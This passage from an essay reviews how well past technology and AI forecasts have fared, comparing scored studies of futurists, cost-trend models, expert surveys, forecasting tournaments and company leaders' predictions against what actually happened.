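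The 76% probably also overstates the forecasts' accuracy somewhat. Kott and Perconti both worked at the Army's research laboratory, which benefits if long-range forecasts look useful, and their judges were Army employees too. The judging took place at least a year before the deadline. The study also leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted, which the two researchers acknowledge is a serious gap. They repeated the figure, as "76% or better", in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

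### Three novelists and Ray Kurzweil

Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky says in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work because these men were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it).

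The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Each percentage leaves out the ambiguous cases.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Together the three were right 171 times and wrong 218 times, a hit rate of 44%. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss lowers the rate to 37%. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

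In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also expected vehicles that hover a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein's record is worse than his overall success rate suggests, because many of his correct predictions were obvious or hard to interpret. Karnofsky mentions Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel.

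Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for specific years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and those for 2019 into 105. He asked volunteers to mark each statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say they could not decide. For 2009, they chose true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. For 2019, they chose false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true, and 52% of all verdicts were plain "false". Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same book, so the difference is more likely to reflect the extra ten years than differences between forecasters.

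Kurzweil estimates that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited to support that figure, and found that 7% were accurate. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Luu's figures are so far below Arb's that the two studies must have measured different things.

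Vague wording explains part of the difference. In 1964 Clarke predicted that perhaps within fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct because he takes it to mean making a business call. A stricter judge could object that a banker in Tahiti would have to get up in the middle of the night to talk to London. Scoring such cases generously across a whole book can easily make a poor record look respectable.

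Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasters and predictions are included. Luu began with people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom make a living from bold claims. Arb searched for every prediction it could find, including dull ones about rocket engines. Forecasters can also raise their hit rates by choosing safe topics. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions.

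The scorers also had different aims. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether all long-range prediction is hopeless. A hit rate of 40–50% on surprising claims is enough to show that it isn't. Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust, and he scored the predictions himself. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu's article, also attributes part of the dispute to different ways of evaluating track records.

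Luu's percentages therefore depend heavily on his own standards, but his criticism of Kurzweil's method is easier to check. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest lives can become. Kurzweil has since postponed his date for the faster gains by more than one year for each year that passed.

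Here are the results side by side.

| Scored by | Sample | Years ahead | Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 forecasts | Up to 10 | Right date, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Same study | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | About 20–30 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
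| Arb Research | 389 clear predictions by three writers | 30 or more | Judged right or wrong | 44% |
| Volunteers | Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 | True or weakly true | About half |
| Volunteers | Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 | Same | About a quarter |

### How forecast errors grow

Most of these predictions were yes-or-no claims. For a trend, it's possible to work out how large the errors should be. In 2016 the economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a simple model on the costs of 53 technologies. In the model, the logarithm of a cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the yearly fall from m years of data and extends it t years ahead. If the typical shock has size K, then the typical error in the logarithm is

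K × √(t + t²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from a slight error in the slope the forecaster estimated from past data, and its effect grows with every year of the forecast. For example, suppose a cost has halved every seven years, shocks are typically about 15%, and the forecaster has 20 years of data.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error |
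|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | Factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | 7.2-fold | Factor of 2.6 |

The forecaster should expect the technology to be about seven times cheaper after twenty years, with roughly a two-thirds chance that it will be between 3 and 19 times cheaper. That range is wide, but it doesn't include the cost staying the same. With only two years of data, the second term would be the larger one in a forecast three years ahead.

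Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from many points in the past, using only the data available at each point. They found that errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the theory predicts, once they accounted for the fact that a surprise in one year tends to carry over partly into the next. This carryover makes long forecasts less certain.

The result applies to technologies that are already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped those without a reliable downward trend in price. Coal would have failed that test, since its price has fluctuated for 150 years without falling in the long run. The model also treats the average rate of progress as constant, so it can't be used to predict a limit.

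In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared earlier expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from simple models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models extended the cost trend over time, and others tied the fall in cost to the total amount that manufacturers had produced. The models' ranges included the true cost more often than the experts' did. Both experts and models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably in part because governments had started to support clean energy.

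### Vehicle speed

According to Damien Broderick in *The Spike*, researchers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the highest speeds vehicles had reached and extended the curve in 1953. The extended curve indicated that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years and leave the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe flew past the Moon in January 1959.

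The apparent success of this extrapolation depended on the shape of the curve. The Wright brothers flew at about 50 km/h in 1903, and Chuck Yeager reached about 2,600 km/h in December 1953. Speed therefore doubled every nine years on average. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, another 3.4 doublings, so steady exponential growth in the speed of piloted aircraft would have reached it around 1983. Only a super-exponential curve would have reached it in the 1950s.

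In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, took such a curve further in *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*, an article in the magazine *Analog*. His speed curve became vertical around 1982, which would have meant vehicles with no speed limit. But the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe used the Sun's gravity to reach about 690,000 km/h as it passed the Sun in 2024, which is less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

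The speed curve did not account for Tsiolkovsky's equation, under which doubling a rocket's gain in speed squares the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Reaching orbit needs a ratio of 8.5. Doubling the gain in speed raises the ratio to 72, and doubling it again raises it to about 5,200. Steady doublings of speed therefore require masses that grow faster than exponentially. The speed record had risen as propellers gave way to jets and then rockets, but no practical successor to chemical rockets was ready to carry people. There was also little demand for more speed. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as in 1960 because flying faster uses much more fuel.

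### Transistors

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, almost exactly one every two years. About five of those doublings came from larger chips, so density doubled roughly every two and a half years.

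For decades these smaller transistors were also faster, for a reason that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and if they also cut the voltage by a factor of 1.4, the square of the voltage halves. They can then raise the frequency by a factor of 1.4 while each transistor uses half as much power, so the whole chip runs faster without getting hotter.

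This stopped working around 2005. At very low voltages, transistors no longer switch off completely, and current leaks through them. If the voltage can't be lowered, each transistor in the calculation above uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Clock speeds had doubled every 2.7 years, from 0.74 MHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. At that pace they would have passed 500 GHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached a little over 6 GHz.

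Transistor counts kept rising, and chip designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel. Programs that could split up their work, including those that train neural networks, kept getting faster, but other programs gained much less. Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers expected this change well in advance and that undergraduates learned about it in class. At the same time, Kurzweil was predicting ever-accelerating computer performance. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it.

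### Solar power

People who distrusted the downward trend in solar prices were further off than those who trusted it. Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and less than 40 cents by 2019. The price fell by about 20% each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. This pattern is called Wright's law, after an engineer who found it in aircraft production in the 1930s.

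Many official and academic forecasters expected the fall in solar costs to slow down. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of these costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large economic models that inform climate policy. On average, the modellers expected costs to fall by 2.6% a year, and none expected as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which compounds to a fall of 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

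The International Energy Agency, whose annual outlook many governments rely on, repeatedly projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2020 it lowered its estimate of the cost of solar electricity by 20–50% from the previous year's outlook, depending on the region. It said the best solar projects offered some of the cheapest electricity in history.

A simple extrapolation would have predicted the progress of solar power much better than cautious forecasters did. But caution would have served them well with nuclear power, which enthusiasts in the 1950s expected to become extremely cheap. One difference is that factories make small, identical solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them, whereas companies build only a few huge nuclear plants at a time.

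### Genome sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of reading a human genome for two decades, and its data show how the same series can mislead people in both directions.

| Date | Cost per genome | Time to halve since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | About 20 months |
| January 2012 | $7,700 | About 5 months |
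| May 2022 | $525 | About 32 months |

Someone who extended the first trend from October 2007 would have expected a genome to cost over $1 million in January 2012, about 150 times the actual cost. The trend broke because laboratories switched from machines that read at most a few hundred DNA fragments at once to machines that read millions. Someone who then extended the new trend would have expected a genome to cost a twentieth of a cent by May 2022, when the actual cost was about a million times higher.

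Knowing the mechanism would have helped more with the second mistake than with the first. Outsiders in 2007 could hardly have known how well the new machines would work. By 2012 it was clear that the main gain had come from a one-time change of method. Laboratories still had to pay for chemicals, staff and equipment, and none of these was halving in price every five months.

### Which predictions came true?

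Predictions about computing and information did best in the studies by Albright, Fye and Kott, even though these researchers used different samples and rules. Albright points to steady trends as the reason, but Fye and colleagues say that their data do not explain the pattern. Still, many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 were about computers.

The evidence on how far ahead people can predict is mixed. Mullins (2018) had been on Fye's team, and in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* she applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts for ten years ahead or more. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. For technology forecasts alone it was 37%, far above the 14% in the earlier study.

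The choice of documents may explain the difference, because Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, selected them partly for their analytical rigour. The rule is also very generous at long range: a forecast for 30 years ahead can be nine years out and still count as correct. A careful forecast for 2050 may therefore do as well by this standard as a careless one for 2035. But when the same forecaster uses the same method, as in Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 or Farmer and Lafond's model, there is good reason to expect larger errors further ahead.

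In Mullins's sample, 48% of the forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. This gap overstates the advantage of trend forecasts, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and the trend forecasts came from three documents with very different success rates: 68% for a NASA report on space, 42.5% for a United Nations study of cities and 20% for one on agriculture. Mullins also scored 32 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and 12 succeeded.

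Other evidence, including Meng's comparison, favors measured trends over opinion. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that specialists did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Luu disagrees about expertise, because the best forecasters he found, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft in its early decades, knew their subject very well. He admits that he picked them from memory, so this comparison is weak, but it fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are good at judging whether something will happen.

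Past measurements improve a prediction mainly when they measure the quantity being predicted. Forecasters who predicted the price of solar panels from past prices did well. Those who used past speed records to predict interstellar travel did not, because nobody had measured the energy and money that each further doubling of speed would take. Even closely related quantities can stop rising together. In 2000, an engineer who trusted Moore's law could have predicted the number of transistors on a 2020 chip quite accurately and still overestimated how fast the chip would run by a factor of about a hundred.

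## How have predictions about AI fared?

People who forecast computer hardware could extend a steady trend. For most of AI's history nobody had a comparable measure of machine intelligence, so people who predicted its progress relied mainly on judgement. They greatly overestimated progress in some cases and greatly underestimated it in others.

### Machines that came later than promised

In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes this proposal as one of its five case studies.

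Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both attended, made more specific predictions in a 1958 paper. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs. They had some grounds for confidence, since their program had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But a computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the paper. It is harder to date the first important new theorem discovered and proved by a computer, but a good candidate is from 1996, when a program settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.

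In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The computers of 1985 could not understand a children's story or walk across a cluttered room. Early researchers had started with logic and chess, which people find hard, and assumed that seeing, moving and talking would be easier.

People making later predictions could draw on systems that already worked. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and many of them used AI. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong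 about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility for the result.

Carmakers made similar promises. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Ford planned to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2021, but shut down the venture developing the technology in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities. The technology works, but ten years after the promises almost every car still needs a driver. A prototype that handles an ordinary trip can look nearly finished when its engineers still have years of work left on rare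 situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

### Machines that came sooner, or were never supposed to come

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program from MIT beat him. He was describing the programs of the time, so it is a little unfair to call this a failed prediction, as people often do. He also explained why he expected programs to struggle. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves for each side means considering 30⁸, or about 660 billion, sequences. He argued that good human players sense which part of the board matters instead of counting out moves this way, and he doubted that programs could do the same.

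Dreyfus was right about how quickly the possibilities multiply. But a program can stop examining a line of play once it finds a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative. In the best case, this cuts the number of sequences to examine from 660 billion to under two million. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second, won in 1997 without a grandmaster's intuition. Like Rutherford on atomic energy, Dreyfus had found a real obstacle to one method but underestimated the ways round it.

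People expected computers to take much longer to master Go than chess, because Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years. Less than two years later, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but he had no way to tell how much neural networks would improve them.

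Claims about the limits of language models have sometimes failed even faster. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a system trained only on text would never learn, however large it became, that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. Before the end of the year, OpenAI's models correctly answered a question about this example, which LeCun had presented as a test. He could reply that one right answer does not amount to an understanding of the physical world, and he still thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

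Some sceptical predictions have come true. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) credits Gary Marcus with predicting that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set in a bet about 2027. She says she was wrong to doubt in 2023 that language models would soon solve puzzles such as writing twenty words with exactly two double repetitions and two triple ones, and that she underestimated models that reason before answering.

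### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Anecdotes cannot show whether people tend to predict AI too early. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

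The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years or more. Many predictions still clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had similar time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

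Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts did no better than amateurs, since the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they took to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could be counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

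Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Among the groups, people working on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because those who thought it was a century away had chosen to work on something else. Some clustering remains in every group except "others", but the samples are small, and Grace still considered about thirty of the 95 entries dubious.

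The cluster of predictions is weak evidence that experts pick a date close enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them, though it is often taken as proof. About two thirds of the predictions lie outside the range, and people who do not expect AI for two hundred years seldom publish a date. The failure of a prediction made in 1965 for 1985 also does not show that a similar one made in 2010 for 2030 will fail.

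### Three surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they can include researchers who don't volunteer predictions. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has asked large numbers of published AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked other researchers when every occupation could be fully automated.

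| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the predicted date for machines doing every occupation is always at least 69 years later than the date for every task. If a change of wording can move the answer that far, neither date deserves much trust. The predicted date for every task also hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT.

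The questions about smaller milestones are more useful, because many of their dates have arrived. These are five of the 32 from 2016.

| Task | Date with a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots were still much slower |
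| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Language models did so by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 in 2025, on a paper where the best student got 90 |

DeepSeek reported its result itself, for a contest held a year earlier, but the result still came about 25 years before the date the researchers predicted. In the same survey, Grace and her colleagues asked when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as a human plays. That is a much harder problem than beating them with unlimited practice, but people sometimes quote the forecast, which fell in the 2030s, as a blunder because AlphaGo had just won.

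### Forecasters who gave probabilities

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

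| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered MATH and MMLU results this high extremely unlikely. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly optimistic. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain the error. But Steinhardt had separately paid a group with a good track record, which used different software, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

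The MATH result came from a Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google announced it on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Records rise in jumps, so a forecaster can be roughly right about the long-run pace and still miss badly on a given date, or the reverse.

Forecasters improved with practice. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both were near the middle of what he expected. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU score.

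The largest comparison of experts and forecasters began the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports these predicted probabilities for the AI results that occurred.

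| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Both groups of forecasters had thought this very unlikely, and the superforecasters had put the odds at more than 40 to 1 against.

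Experts' AI forecasts in the table may have been more accurate because experts tend to expect faster progress, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, experts forecast a price of $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

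### A year of forecasts by people who expected fast progress

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares AI progress in 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people who took an online survey around the start of that year. Most of them already believed that AI would advance quickly, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
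|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
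| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents did much better on benchmarks than the forecasters of 2021. They were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. They expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be, and they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But many of them also assumed that revenue would double or triple annually, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

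The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the benchmark may be partly to blame. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so the forecast of 88% may have been higher than a system could score without cheating. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% and doubted that it explained the miss.

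People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year's results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the long run. Similarly, accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to how much danger people saw in the rest of the century.

### Grading *AI 2027*

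The story in *AI 2027* begins in 2025, so its early predictions could soon be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives each numerical prediction a pace. For example, if the scenario had a company's value reach a certain level in two months and it actually took six, the pace would be one third. The group averaged the paces within each subject, such as computing power or benchmarks, and then across the subjects. By this measure, progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario (58–66%, depending on the type of average). A direct average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but the group considers this a worse indicator because seven of them are about computing power.

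| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which AI takes over programming on the scenario's schedule. It was rising at 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

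The poorest grade was for how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, partly because the forecasters later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. A new METR experiment had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters' new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start. In a reply to readers, one forecaster said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

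At 65% of the scenario's pace, its dramatic events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. That makes the scenario look behind schedule rather than absurd. But the group graded its own predictions, and it rated most of those without numbers as on pace. Some of these were easy. The group admits that its account of how companies train models to be helpful and honest was already true when it published. The grading also covers only the nine months after publication, and the scenario's boldest claims are about later years. Since the grading, revenue has moved further ahead of the prediction and valuations have largely caught up, according to a comment by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts.

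Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, published an earlier forecast that covers a longer period. *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021, describes the following five years year by year. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes it as remarkably accurate but lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo expected a program to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high level in 2025, but one did so in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that never came. The blog's author is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, so he isn't a neutral judge.

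The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made similar predictions in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, including AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as clearly wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade away.

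### What company heads promised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in a year. Taylor judges the first claim false in any sense that matters, because even if AI wrote a high share of the lines, it would not necessarily be doing that share of the work. The share of lines was also below his forecast at Anthropic, which had more reason than other companies to adopt its own tools quickly. The company reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May, eight months after Amodei's six-month deadline. But the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and someone who dismissed his claim and predicted 10% for May 2026 would have been much further off about Anthropic than he was.

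Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marks as mostly false. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programming agents sold very well, and Anthropic's had reached a revenue rate of $500 million a year by September, but agents for everyday errands, such as booking a trip, struggled to attract users. Altman's prediction is hard to prove wrong because people can disagree about what counts as a material change.

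Anthropic has also predicted that systems able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for days or weeks will emerge by early 2027, a deadline that has almost arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% under a precise definition, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

Employees of the same companies have sometimes done better by predicting something narrower. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to work on their own for eight hours by the middle of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February on METR's measure, at 50% success. Even the lower figure from METR's unpublished tasks, a little over 7 hours, was close to his prediction months before the date he gave. He was extending a measured trend, and no comparable series of measurements existed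 for AI "smarter than any human".

### Do people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate effects?

The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 suggest that people underestimate how well AI will score on tests, while Hinton's remark about radiologists and the promises about self-driving cars suggest that they overestimate how soon it will change the world. Open Philanthropy (2023) found a somewhat similar pattern in 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

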